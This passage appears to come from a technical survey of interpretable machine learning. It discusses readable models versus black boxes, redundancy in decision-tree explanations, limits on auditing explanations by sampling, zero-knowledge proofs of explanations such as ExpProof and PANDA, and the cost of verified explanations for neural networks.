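Data entry errors are another problem, because COMPAS requires a long form. Rudin calculates that if clerks make an error in 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one. A proof about the model would not catch such an error, because it takes the recorded values as given.

Rudin argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, particularly when the data has meaningful features such as age and income. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data than by switching algorithms.

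COMPAS is a fairly weak benchmark, since experts designed it by hand, as Rudin acknowledges. Rudin offers better support by reporting that standard machine-learning methods also predict reoffending no better than readable models do. The German Credit experiment fits this pattern, with Bordt and colleagues' boosted trees 76% accurate and their logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, 74% accurate. But few people could follow a weighted sum of twenty features in their heads, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, says that simple and accurate models exist for many real datasets, but a lender would still have to find out whether its own dataset is one of them.

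Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, which would make companies look for one. A weaker version would only require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin expects resistance, because a company can charge for a secret score with 130 factors but would struggle to sell three published rules.

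Bordt and colleagues agree that a society unwilling to give companies any discretion would have to forbid black boxes. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposing interests. A lender using a readable model would still choose the features and training data, and could pick whichever of several equally accurate models looks best.

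### A readable tree with a redundant test

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply in *No silver bullet* (2023) that even readable models need explaining. They call a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it and find a minimal set of features that is sufficient for a decision. They argue that even decision trees fail this standard. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and the results form a path to a decision, which people usually treat as the explanation.

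The lender's rule is a small decision tree. It checks income first, then group membership, then debt, and stops as soon as the decision is clear.

| Path through the tree | Decision | Redundant test |
|---|---|---|
| low income | refuse | none |
| high income, member | approve | none |
| high income, not a member, low debt | approve | not a member |
| high income, not a member, high debt | refuse | high income |

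The applicant (1,1,0) follows the third path. If she reads it as the explanation, she may think that being outside the favoured group helped her. But her income and low debt were sufficient, and the lender would also have approved her if she were a member. Testing debt before membership removes the redundant test from her path, but the path for (1,0,1) then includes a redundant test for high debt. Every tree that computes this rule has a redundant test on at least one path.

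Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found a tree of the same form in a textbook, where it predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. They then used two programs to learn trees from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained a redundant test. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be accurate and small, the share ranged from 55% to 75%.

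The gap between the number of features a decision tree tests and the number sufficient to explain its decision can be as large as the number of features allows. If a model outputs "yes" whenever at least one of its features is "yes", any decision tree for it must have a path that tests every feature and finds a "yes" only at the last one. That last answer is sufficient by itself to explain the decision.

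These results are less damaging to Rudin's position than they may seem. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees are not interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, but Rudin does not accept any single definition. A path with a redundant test is still sufficient, so the applicant who reads it gets a true explanation that is longer than necessary. An auditor who reads the lender's whole tree also sees that it asks about group membership, which the minimal set {I, D} would hide.

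Lists of rules are a more serious difficulty, because reading off the rule that applied can give a wrong explanation. *No silver bullet* describes a list over six yes/no features in which the second rule applies because features 2, 4 and 6 are "yes". Those three values do not guarantee the decision, because if features 1 and 3 also became "yes", the first rule would apply instead and reverse it. A correct minimal set is features 3, 4 and 6, which few people would find by reading the list.

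Rudin's three rules are easier, but they also take some thought. When the list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences, none of the rules applies, so there is no rule to quote. Her clean record, together with either her sex or her age, is sufficient for that prediction.

Software can do this quickly for small models. Izza and colleagues' program removed the redundant tests from a whole tree in less than a third of a second on average. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev therefore see good reason to use trees and rule lists, because a computer can explain them rigorously and quickly. A lender with such a model could publish it, as Rudin wants, and give each applicant a sufficient set that anyone could check against the published rules.

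## The case that the model must be fixed and the proof checkable

Anyone can check a sufficient set against published rules, but many lenders keep their models secret, so a customer who receives a proof cannot tell which model it is about. Suppose the lender makes its decisions with I AND (D OR P) but runs its explanation software on a different rule, I AND D. For the refused applicant (1,0,0), the software returns {D}, meaning that her high debt alone guaranteed the refusal. The proof is valid for I AND D, but the claim is false for the model that refused her, which approves (1,0,1), an applicant with the same high debt who belongs to the favoured group.

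On the third view, a guarantee is useful to an outsider only if it covers the model that made the decision and the outsider can check it. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) accept Bordt and colleagues' warning about opposed interests but look for a technical remedy. They point out that a provider can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, swap the model for particular customers, or change it after an audit. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved that no one can detect from a single explanation whether a remote service is lying about the reasons for its decision.

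### Why outsiders cannot check by sampling

A consumer group could collect thousands of customers' decision letters and compare each explanation with the decisions other people received. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data this would take. The auditor in the paper cannot see the model or choose the inputs. She gets a random sample of n people, with the decision and explanation for each.

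In their framework, an explanation for a person x consists of a region R that contains x and a simple rule g that should match the model f inside that region. For a sufficient set, R contains everyone in the domain who has the same values as x on the listed features, and g always returns the decision f(x). Anchors and LIME also fit the framework, but SHAP does not, because its scores do not define a region. The *local loss* measures how often the explanation is wrong:

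> local loss at x = the probability that g(x′) ≠ f(x′) for a random person x′ in R

A true sufficient set has a local loss of zero. The auditor chooses a threshold, such as 5%, and estimates the share of people whose explanations have a local loss at or above it. The difficulty of this estimate depends on the *locality*, λ, the probability that a random person falls inside the smallest region the provider uses.

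Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold and one for the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a model, with explanations of locality λ, for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time whenever

> n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here c₀ and c₁ are fixed positive constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the amount of data the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Only people inside a region can show whether its explanation is right, and a small region contains few of them. Combining weak evidence from many regions can fail, because the proof constructs models for which a handful of people from each region reveal nothing.

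In the lender example, every minimal sufficient set covers at least a quarter of the applicants if all eight kinds are equally common, so a modest sample would be enough. But if an explanation fixes 20 yes/no features that are independent and evenly split, only one person in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, has all 20 values. A consumer group with 10,000 letters would have about a 1% chance of finding another person who shares them. To expect a hundred, it would need letters from about 105 million people. Each additional fixed feature halves the share of people who match and so doubles the sample needed.

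This example illustrates locality but not the theorem, which assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, as weight does. Continuous features can make explanations even more local. If an explanation fixes someone's income to the cent, hardly anyone else will be in the region, so a range would be easier to audit. Correlated features can help, because people who share some of the values are more likely to share the rest.

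The theorem describes the worst case, and some explanations are easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that works when the regions are reasonably large, and they think auditors can check Anchors explanations of tables with few features. They are much more pessimistic about data with many dimensions. In one of their examples, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one point in a billion.

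An auditor could not confirm a guarantee by sampling, even if the region were large. If 300 sampled people fall in the region and all get the predicted decision, she can be 95% confident that the explanation fails for at most about 1% of such people. That would support an Anchors rule, which allows some failures, but a sufficient set allows none.

An auditor who can submit made-up applicants avoids the problem of small regions, since she can keep the 20 features fixed and vary the others. But the other features may have too many combinations to test, and the lender might answer her from a different model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit such explanations in high dimensions and that a third party needs more access to the model. They leave open what kind of access would be enough.

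### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Giving every customer the model would solve the problem, but lenders regard their models as trade secrets, and a model can leak information about the people in its training data. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) says that verification is in tension with privacy because a verifier needs full access to the model and the input. Two cryptographic tools can give outsiders some of the same assurance without this access.

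A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The lender feeds the model and a random number into a public function and publishes the short value that comes out. This value reveals nothing about the model, and the lender cannot feasibly find a second model that produces the same value. The lender has to publish one value for everybody, because otherwise it could commit to a different model for each customer.

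The envelope does not show that the lender uses the model inside. To prove that it does, the lender needs a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The statement could be that the committed model returns "refuse" when given this applicant's features. An honest lender can always produce a convincing proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

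*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two tools work together. The lender commits to a model, the auditor examines it through zero-knowledge proofs, and each customer later receives a proof that the same model decided her case. A lender that changed models after the audit could not produce the customer's proof. In the example of the refused applicant, a lender that committed to I AND (D OR P) could not prove that {D} was sufficient. A lender that committed to I AND D could prove it, but would also have to refuse (1,0,1).

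Luck and colleagues also warn that a certificate based on test data the provider already knows may not hold once the model is in use. A proof of sufficiency does not have this weakness, because it covers every input in its domain instead of relying on test data.

Commitments would also help an authority that can demand the whole model. The authority could check that the model it receives matches the published commitment and the proofs that customers received, rather than having to trust that the lender handed over the model it uses on customers.

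### What ExpProof proves

Yadav and colleagues built ExpProof to apply these tools to LIME. A bank first commits to the parameters of its model. The model's architecture is public, and the bank either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them too. Each customer then sends her data and gets back a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model.

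A bank that controlled the randomness in LIME's altered copies of the customer's data could keep regenerating them until it liked the explanation. In ExpProof, the bank therefore commits to a random number in advance, and the customer sends one of her own with her data. The sum of the two numbers determines the copies, so neither side can control them alone. The bank proves that it generated the copies from this sum and that the committed model produced the outputs for them.

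The bank must also prove that LIME's formula fits those outputs about as well as possible. Finding the best formula inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank finds a formula beforehand and proves only that it is close to the best. It does this by solving a related problem, called the dual, which gives a lower limit on the error of any formula. If the bank's formula has an error of 10.2 and the lower limit is 10.1, the formula's error is within 0.1 of the lowest possible.

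Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult and German credit data and a third dataset about credit. With 300 altered copies per explanation, the bank needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof on a server with 64 processors. The customer needed at most 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. A bank with 10,000 applications a day would need up to 250 hours of computing per day, or about ten such servers running around the clock. It could avoid most of this computing by producing proofs only for customers who ask.

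The models were very small, however. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. ExpProof also has to round a network's parameters to four decimal places, which made the networks about 1% less accurate.

A more serious limitation is that ExpProof proves only that the bank ran LIME correctly. LIME's explanation can still be wrong, so ExpProof could certify an explanation of the kind that Ignatiev and colleagues refuted with a solver. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also need to be faithful, stable and robust to manipulation, and that ExpProof cannot stop a bank from training a model to produce harmless-looking explanations.

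BorderLIME addresses one known weakness of LIME. If a customer is far from the point where the decision would change, all the altered copies may get the same decision, and LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME searches in several random directions for the nearest input with a different decision and explains the model there instead. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as ordinary LIME's, but each proof took nearly five minutes.

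ExpProof also assumes that the customer supplies the data herself. In the Austrian case, the credit agency held the data about CK, so a proof would help her only if she could also see and check the values the agency had fed into the model.

### What a proof of sufficiency would need

A lender could use much the same protocol to prove that a set of features S is sufficient. It would commit to its model and state the applicant's features, the decision, S and the domain. It would then prove that no input in the domain matches the applicant on S but gets a different decision. Sufficiency does not depend on random copies, but the shared random number could still set the order in which the lender tries to drop features. This would prevent the lender from choosing an order that keeps group membership out of the explanation.

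Sufficiency is hard to prove in zero knowledge because the claim covers every input in the domain. Zero-knowledge proofs work well when the prover holds evidence that is quick to check. A counterexample that disproves sufficiency can be checked with one run of the model. Proving sufficiency requires a verifier, and the record of a complete verifier's search can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Methods that compute ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer leave a much shorter record, but they sometimes fail to determine whether the explanation is sufficient.

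Proving that the set is minimal would be easier. For each feature in S, the lender needs one counterexample showing that the other features are not enough, and it can prove that it has one without revealing it. A set of nine features would require nine runs of the model inside the proof, while ExpProof requires 300 for one LIME explanation.

No published system appears to prove sufficiency in this way as of late 2026. The closest is probably PANDA (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026, *Certified but Private*), which proves that a secret network gives the same classification to every input within a stated distance of x. In effect, this proves that the *empty* set of features is sufficient within that distance, because every feature may vary. To prove that S is sufficient, the lender would hold the features in S fixed and let only the others vary. This looks like a small change to the mathematics,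 because PANDA uses the distance only when it calculates the range of each unit.

The model's owner first runs an ordinary verifier called CROWN on its own computer. CROWN encloses each unit's response curve between two straight lines and combines the lines, layer by layer, into limits on the network's output. PANDA commits to the model and to all of CROWN's intermediate results, then proves that each step is correct.

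In one of these steps, the owner has to prove that a line never goes below a curve anywhere in an interval. The interval contains infinitely many points, but Zhong and colleagues show that for the S-shaped curves used in many networks, it is enough to check four: the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The gap between the line and the curve can only be smallest at one of these points, so if the line is not below the curve at any of them, it is not below it anywhere in the interval.

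| System | What it proves | Network tested | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | the bank ran LIME correctly | two layers of 16 units | up to 1.5 min | up to 0.12 s | 13 KB |
| ExpProof with BorderLIME | the bank ran BorderLIME correctly | two layers of 16 units | 4.9 min | 0.30 s | 18 KB |
| PANDA, simplest units (ReLU) | no nearby input changes the class | 2.9 million parameters | 3.8 min | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
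| PANDA, S-shaped units (tanh) | no nearby input changes the class | 2.9 million parameters | 5.6 min | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

These networks are much larger than earlier systems of this kind could handle. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced zero-knowledge proofs that a secret network is fair, but Zhong and colleagues report that it can only support networks with about 100 parameters. *FairZK* (2025) reaches 47 million parameters and produces a proof in 343 seconds. However, it uses the parameters and summary information about the inputs to prove a limit on the unfairness of the model as a whole, so it cannot show why one applicant was refused.

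Song and colleagues' system hides the customer's data as well as the model. According to Zhong and colleagues, it assumes that the provider's server follows the protocol, which a distrustful customer cannot take for granted.

PANDA could fail to prove that an explanation is sufficient even when it is, because CROWN is not a complete verifier. This would probably happen more often if the free features could take any value in the domain, because two straight lines enclose a curve less tightly over a wide interval. PANDA also reveals the number and size of the network's layers. The code that Zhong and colleagues tested leaves out the part that keeps the parameters secret. They expect adding it to increase the proving time by only a small factor, but warn against using the current code to protect a confidential model.

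### Whether the verifier can be trusted

A verifier with a bug could report that no counterexample exists when one does. In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), Marques-Silva writes that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the programs behind them for bugs. In 2025, he and three colleagues examined PyXAI, a program from the French laboratory CRIL that computes provably sufficient explanations for tree-based models, and reported that it produced many incorrect results.

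PyXAI's developers confirmed one bug in their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. When equal numbers of trees in a random forest voted for and against a decision, the program sometimes broke the tie wrongly and returned a false explanation. The developers fixed this, but attributed most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions.

Their example could describe a model that approves a medicine for patients over 5 who are either no older than 30 or have not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, Marques-Silva and his colleagues would accept only one minimal explanation, "age = 25". PyXAI gives two, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". All three guarantee approval, but Marques-Silva and his colleagues would not count the last as minimal, because it mentions the vaccine when age alone is enough. PyXAI's developers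 prefer conditions to exact values because conditions cover more patients and are easier for a doctor to compare with medical rules.

Some of the disagreement therefore concerned what PyXAI was meant to prove. An auditor would have to agree on this with the lender in advance, or the lender could defend almost any odd result as a matter of definition. The tie-breaking bug, however, produced explanations that were false by either side's standard. An auditor who has the model could have caught these by checking each explanation with an independent program.

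Many solvers can record proofs for a separate program to check, and Katz and his colleagues built a version of their neural network verifier, Marabou, that does the same. When Marabou finds no counterexample, the proof shows how to add the constraints together to reach a contradiction, so the checker only has to do the addition. For example, if one constraint requires a value to be at least 5 and another requires the same value to be at most 3, adding them gives 5 ≤ 3, which is impossible.

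A real network has units that can be on or off, and the proof may need a separate contradiction for each combination that the verifier had to consider, so it can become very long. Abstraction can make verification easier by letting the verifier work on a simpler network that stands in for the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026) combines abstraction with proof production. The auditor then also needs evidence that whatever holds for the simpler network holds for the original.

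Checking an ordinary proof of this kind requires access to the model, so it suits an authority better than an applicant. PANDA offers applicants a similar check, because its zero-knowledge proof covers each step of CROWN's calculation. If a bug made CROWN produce a wrong limit, the proof of that step should fail. The applicant still has to trust the program that checks the zero-knowledge proof, but that program is the same for every model, and outside experts can examine it.

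Even when a proof is correct, the solver behind it uses exact numbers, while the software that makes the decisions uses rounded, floating-point numbers. Zero-knowledge systems add another difference because they work with whole numbers. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) notes that this reduces their precision.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on PANDA. For their largest networks, its results differed from CROWN's by about 0.01% with the simplest units and by 6.3% with tanh units. PANDA confirmed every claim CROWN had confirmed, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that rounding can never make a false claim pass. They point to a competing system, Azkaban, which tracks possible rounding errors so that its proofs remain valid, though it takes longer and produces much larger proofs. A lender could narrow the gap by making its real decisions with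 the same rounded network that it commits to, though those decisions would be slightly less accurate.

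## How large the explanations are and which models they reach

A provably sufficient explanation is of little use to an applicant if it names hundreds of features, and it cannot be produced at all if no verifier can handle the lender's model. Both problems occur with neural networks. Most measurements come from small image classifiers, where each pixel counts as a feature. Researchers mainly use three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 = 784 pixels), GTSRB (traffic signs, 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, also 1,024 pixels).

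The guarantees for these images are distance-restricted. At a distance of 0.05, each pixel outside the explanation may get darker or lighter by up to 5% of the range from black to white.

### Why the cost grows

The usual procedure tries to drop features one at a time and makes one verifier query for each, so it needs three queries for the lender's model and 784 for an MNIST digit. The queries also get harder as the procedure drops more features, because the verifier must allow all the dropped features to vary.

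A single query can take a very long time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes how current verifiers work. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The verifier first calculates limits on the network's output. If these do not settle the question, it picks a unit whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases and recalculates the limits for each. With 20 undecided units there can be about a million cases, and every further unit doubles the number. Good limits settle most cases early, but this is not guaranteed for a large network.

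Researchers therefore give each query a time limit. If the verifier runs out of time, the feature stays in the explanation. The resulting set is still provably sufficient but may include unnecessary features. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods could guarantee minimal sets only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs.

The smallest sufficient set is even harder to find. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, finding it for a ReLU network is harder than solving NP-complete problems. Guaranteeing a set within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features, is just as hard. For an image with 784 pixels, that factor is about 28. These results concern the worst case, but they help explain why most researchers settle for minimal sets, whose size depends on the order in which the procedure tries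 the features.

### Fewer and easier queries

*VeriX* (2022) tries the pixels one by one, starting with those whose deletion or inversion changes the network's confidence least. Wu, Li and colleagues improved on this system with VeriX+ in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). For each pixel, VeriX+ calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel changed within the permitted distance. It then starts with the pixels that could lower the score least.

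On traffic signs, this order shrank the average explanation from 529 to 334 pixels for a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. For a convolutional network, whose units each take input from a small patch, the average fell from 569 to 356 pixels. On digits, the average fell only slightly, from 187 to 180 pixels for a fully connected network and from 106 to 101 for a convolutional one.

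VeriX+ saves time by testing pixels in batches. It lets half of the pixels vary at once, and if the decision holds, it drops them all from the explanation after a single query. Otherwise it splits the half again. For the convolutional digit network, this and other speedups cut the average time from 439 to 42 seconds. But batches help only when many pixels can be dropped. If every pixel of a digit belonged in the explanation, VeriX+ could need 1,567 queries instead of 784.

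The size of an explanation can warn an auditor that a prediction may be wrong, even when the explanation has too many pixels to interpret. For one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network recognised the digit correctly and 399 when it did not. A simple classifier that used both explanation size and the network's confidence could tell right predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing.

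Another way to save time is to make each query easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by merging units that behave alike. The resulting network is smaller, and its outputs are ranges that always contain the original network's outputs. If the lowest value in the predicted class's range is above the highest value in every other class's range, the fixed features are sufficient for the smaller network and therefore for the original.

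In one of their examples, fixing two of three features gives ranges of 31 to 59 for the predicted class and 12 to 28 for the other. These don't overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28. These overlap, so the query is inconclusive, even though that feature alone is sufficient in the original network. The program then splits some of the merged units and repeats the query. The ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, so the third feature is shown to be sufficient.

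This method produces the same explanation as the one-by-one procedure. It took 41% less time on MNIST, 36% less on CIFAR-10 and 56% less on GTSRB, though explaining a traffic sign still took nearly three hours. The advantage is larger if the run is stopped early. After 100 seconds on an MNIST digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the one-by-one procedure.

The same experiments provide newer evidence against heuristic explanations. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. The distances were very small, at 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

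Distance also strongly affects explanation size. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues increased it from 0.007 to 0.012 on MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels, so a reported size means little without the distance used.

### Dropping pixels in bulk

FAME, the system that Boumazouza and colleagues built, puts linear bounds on the network's outputs, as CROWN does. It uses these bounds to calculate how much changes to the pixels can help each rival class before that class might overtake the predicted one. The bounds also give the most that each pixel can contribute. FAME can safely drop a batch of pixels if the sum of their maximum contributions stays within the limit for every rival class.

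In an example from the paper, one rival has a budget of 10 and another a budget of 20. Three pixels use 2, 7 and 3 units of the first budget, and 8, 4 and 3 units of the second. FAME starts with the third pixel, which uses at most 30% of either budget, and then adds the first, which uses at most 40%. The totals are then 5 and 11. Adding the second pixel would raise the first total to 12, which is over budget, so FAME leaves it out for now.

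The bounds are loose when many pixels can vary at once. FAME therefore starts by assuming that only a limited number of pixels vary, drops a batch no larger than that number, and recalculates the bounds, which often lets it drop another batch. It individually tests pixels that never fit into a batch.

None of this needs a complete verifier. The resulting explanation is provably sufficient, but it is minimal only in that these bounds cannot justify dropping another pixel. A complete verifier might still find one to drop, so Boumazouza and colleagues finish by running VeriX+.

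They used four networks from the VeriX+ experiments and set the distance to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each, and the convolutional ones have two small convolutional layers followed by a layer of 20 units. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time on an Apple M2 Pro processor. The "exact" rows are for runs in which an optimising solver chose each batch, and the "greedy" rows are for runs that used the shortcut in the example.

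| Method | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | GTSRB, fully connected | GTSRB, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ alone | 280 (13.9 s) | 160 (56.7 s) | 313 (56.2 s) | 338 (185.0 s) |
| FAME, one round, exact | 441 (4.4 s) | 181 (5.6 s) | 237 (9.7 s) | 373 (12.5 s) |
| FAME, one round, greedy | 448 (0.4 s) | 190 (0.5 s) | 243 (1.0 s) | 379 (1.4 s) |
| FAME, repeated rounds, exact | 230 (14.3 s) | 125 (12.4 s) | 332 (12.3 s) | 322 (17.6 s) |
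| FAME, repeated rounds, greedy | 225 (8.8 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 322 (7.4 s) |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | 224 (13.7 s) | 114 (33.8 s) | 333 (9.3 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

With FAME, the final explanations of digits were 20% and 29% smaller than those from VeriX+ alone. On traffic signs the sizes differed little, and for the fully connected network the average size rose from 313 to 333 pixels. An increase is possible because the two methods drop pixels in different orders and can end at different minimal sets.

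The last step often takes a long time for what it achieves. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME produced an explanation of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds. Running VeriX+ for another two minutes removed none of those pixels. An auditor who only needs sufficiency could skip the last step.

The table's one-round figures are a poor guide to explanation size. Boumazouza and colleagues call them explanation sizes in one place and sizes of the dropped set in another. Further rounds should also only remove pixels from an explanation, yet the figure for the fully connected traffic-sign network rises from 243 after one round to 333 after several.

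The other concerns the baseline, VeriX+, for which Wu and colleagues reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels on the same two digit networks at the same distance. Those averages are well below the 280 and 160 in the table, and also below FAME's 224 and 114. Using a different computer should affect the times far more than the sizes. Until someone explains the gap, FAME's advantage in speed is better established than its advantage in size.

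Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small ResNet, a network with shortcuts between its layers, on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2/255, or about 0.008. VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME dropped only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds dropped 476 and took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average of 241 dropped pixels for the complete procedure, so more than three quarters of the image remains in the explanation.

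### Hundreds of thousands of units

De Palma and colleagues sped up the search further with a program called FaVeX. It begins with batches of pixels but switches to single pixels as soon as the verifier fails on a batch, because batches waste time when the explanation is large. It also reuses the input that came closest to changing the decision in one query as a starting point for finding a counterexample in the next. On networks with two hidden layers, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as a search by batches alone.

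For larger networks, they also changed the program so that it sorts the features into those it can prove safe to drop, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it cannot decide in time. The last two groups form the explanation. The program lets undecided features vary in all later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find.

The table gives the average size and time, with the distance in brackets. The two smaller networks have explanations of the ordinary kind.

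| Network | ReLUs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 71 pixels, 21 s (0.1) | not tested |
| two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 83 pixels, 48 s (0.2) | 204 pixels, 14 s (2/255) |
| convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 255 pixels, 10 min (0.25) | 462 pixels, 19 min (8/255) |
| convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 457 pixels, 74 min (0.25) | 733 pixels, 109 min (16/255) |

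The figures for the largest network are averages over only three images per dataset. Its explanations of digits contained an average of 207 pixels with counterexamples and 249 undecided ones. Under the older definition, the same verifier spent four hours on a digit and found no counterexamples, so there was no way to tell which of the 452 pixels in the explanation mattered.

A counterexample is weaker evidence under the new definition, though, because it may depend on changes to undecided features, which the explanation holds fixed. It does not show that the explanation needs the feature being tested. In the researchers' example, from a breast cancer dataset with nine features, the new method returns features 6, 7, 8 and 9, but the older method had already proved that 6, 7 and 9 are sufficient for the same input.

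The two convolutional networks were also trained to be easy to verify, which gave them an advantage. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that even these networks are small for many real applications.

Training for robustness can also shorten explanations. When Wu and colleagues trained a digit network on deliberately altered images, the average explanation for its correct predictions fell from 177 to 128 pixels, while accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point. For 52% of the digits the network recognised correctly, no permitted change could alter the decision, so the empty set of pixels was a sufficient explanation. An empty explanation shows that the network is robust to the permitted changes on that image, but not why it chose that digit.

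### Text

Words are more convenient features than pixels because a sentence has fewer words than an image has pixels, and each word has a meaning. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) computed sufficient sets of words for small networks that label film reviews and tweets of up to 100 words as positive or negative.

These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and words with a similar effect on the label tend to have similar lists. La Malfa and colleagues defined the domain by taking each word's nearest neighbours, often 15 or 25, and drawing the smallest box around their lists. The guarantee covers any replacement inside the boxes, but not added or deleted words. Looser limits can make the explanation useless. For one ten-word review about "the lord of the rings", a distance of 0.1 in a different kind of domain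 was enough to make the explanation include every word.

Unlike VeriX+ and FAME, their algorithms look for the smallest sufficient set. One of them uses counterexamples. For each counterexample, a sufficient set must contain at least one of the changed words, as in Bassan and Katz's rule for pairs. The program finds the smallest set that meets this condition for all the counterexamples collected so far, and the verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If it is not, the verifier supplies another counterexample and the program repeats the search.

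The explanations were usually small, and some exposed mistakes by the models. For example, one network labelled the review "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative. The explanation identified the word "not", which the network had treated as a sign of a bad review instead of combining it with "dreadful".

La Malfa and colleagues also checked Anchors on two of the datasets. Its rules held in at least 97% of sampled cases on average, but at most 12.5% of the rules were sufficient within the boxes, and for one network none were.

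A later test on text used an even more limited setting. In 2025, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues ran their method on a medical benchmark, the only language benchmark in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The method took 0.7 seconds per explanation and returned fewer than seven features on average. But the permitted changes apply to a numerical summary of the sentence, so the features are apparently parts of that summary rather than words a person could read.

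Large language models are far beyond the reach of these methods. The largest network in any of these experiments has 17 million parameters, and even a modest language model has several hundred times as many. De Palma and colleagues tested only simple ReLU networks, which are easier to verify than other designs, and they expect the methods to need substantial changes for text because it is discrete. A model that writes free text also has no fixed list of decisions, so someone would first have to define what about its output must stay the same. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a provably sufficient explanation for a decision by a large language model.

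### Tables of named features

Many credit decisions involve none of these difficulties. Lenders often apply a weighted sum or a set of decision trees to a table of named features, and for the simpler models an exact explanation takes little computation.

Suppose a lender gives 3 points for high income, 2 for low debt, 1 for a steady job and 1 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 4. An applicant with all four has 7 points, 3 more than she needs. To explain the approval, the lender drops the features worth the fewest points, as long as the dropped points total no more than 3. Dropping the job and the home removes 2 points. Dropping low debt as well would remove 4, so the explanation is high income and low debt. This procedure always finds a smallest sufficient set, and the guarantee covers every possible applicant, not only those within some distance of this one.

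FAME calculates its budgets with the same arithmetic, because its bounds replace the network with weighted sums. Those sums only approximate the network, whereas this lender's model is itself a weighted sum.

A minimal set is also easy to find for a single decision tree, and Izza and colleagues' program did so quickly. Finding one for a large collection of trees can be hard in theory, as it is for neural networks, but in practice Ignatiev and colleagues' solver was able to do it for boosted trees on public credit datasets.

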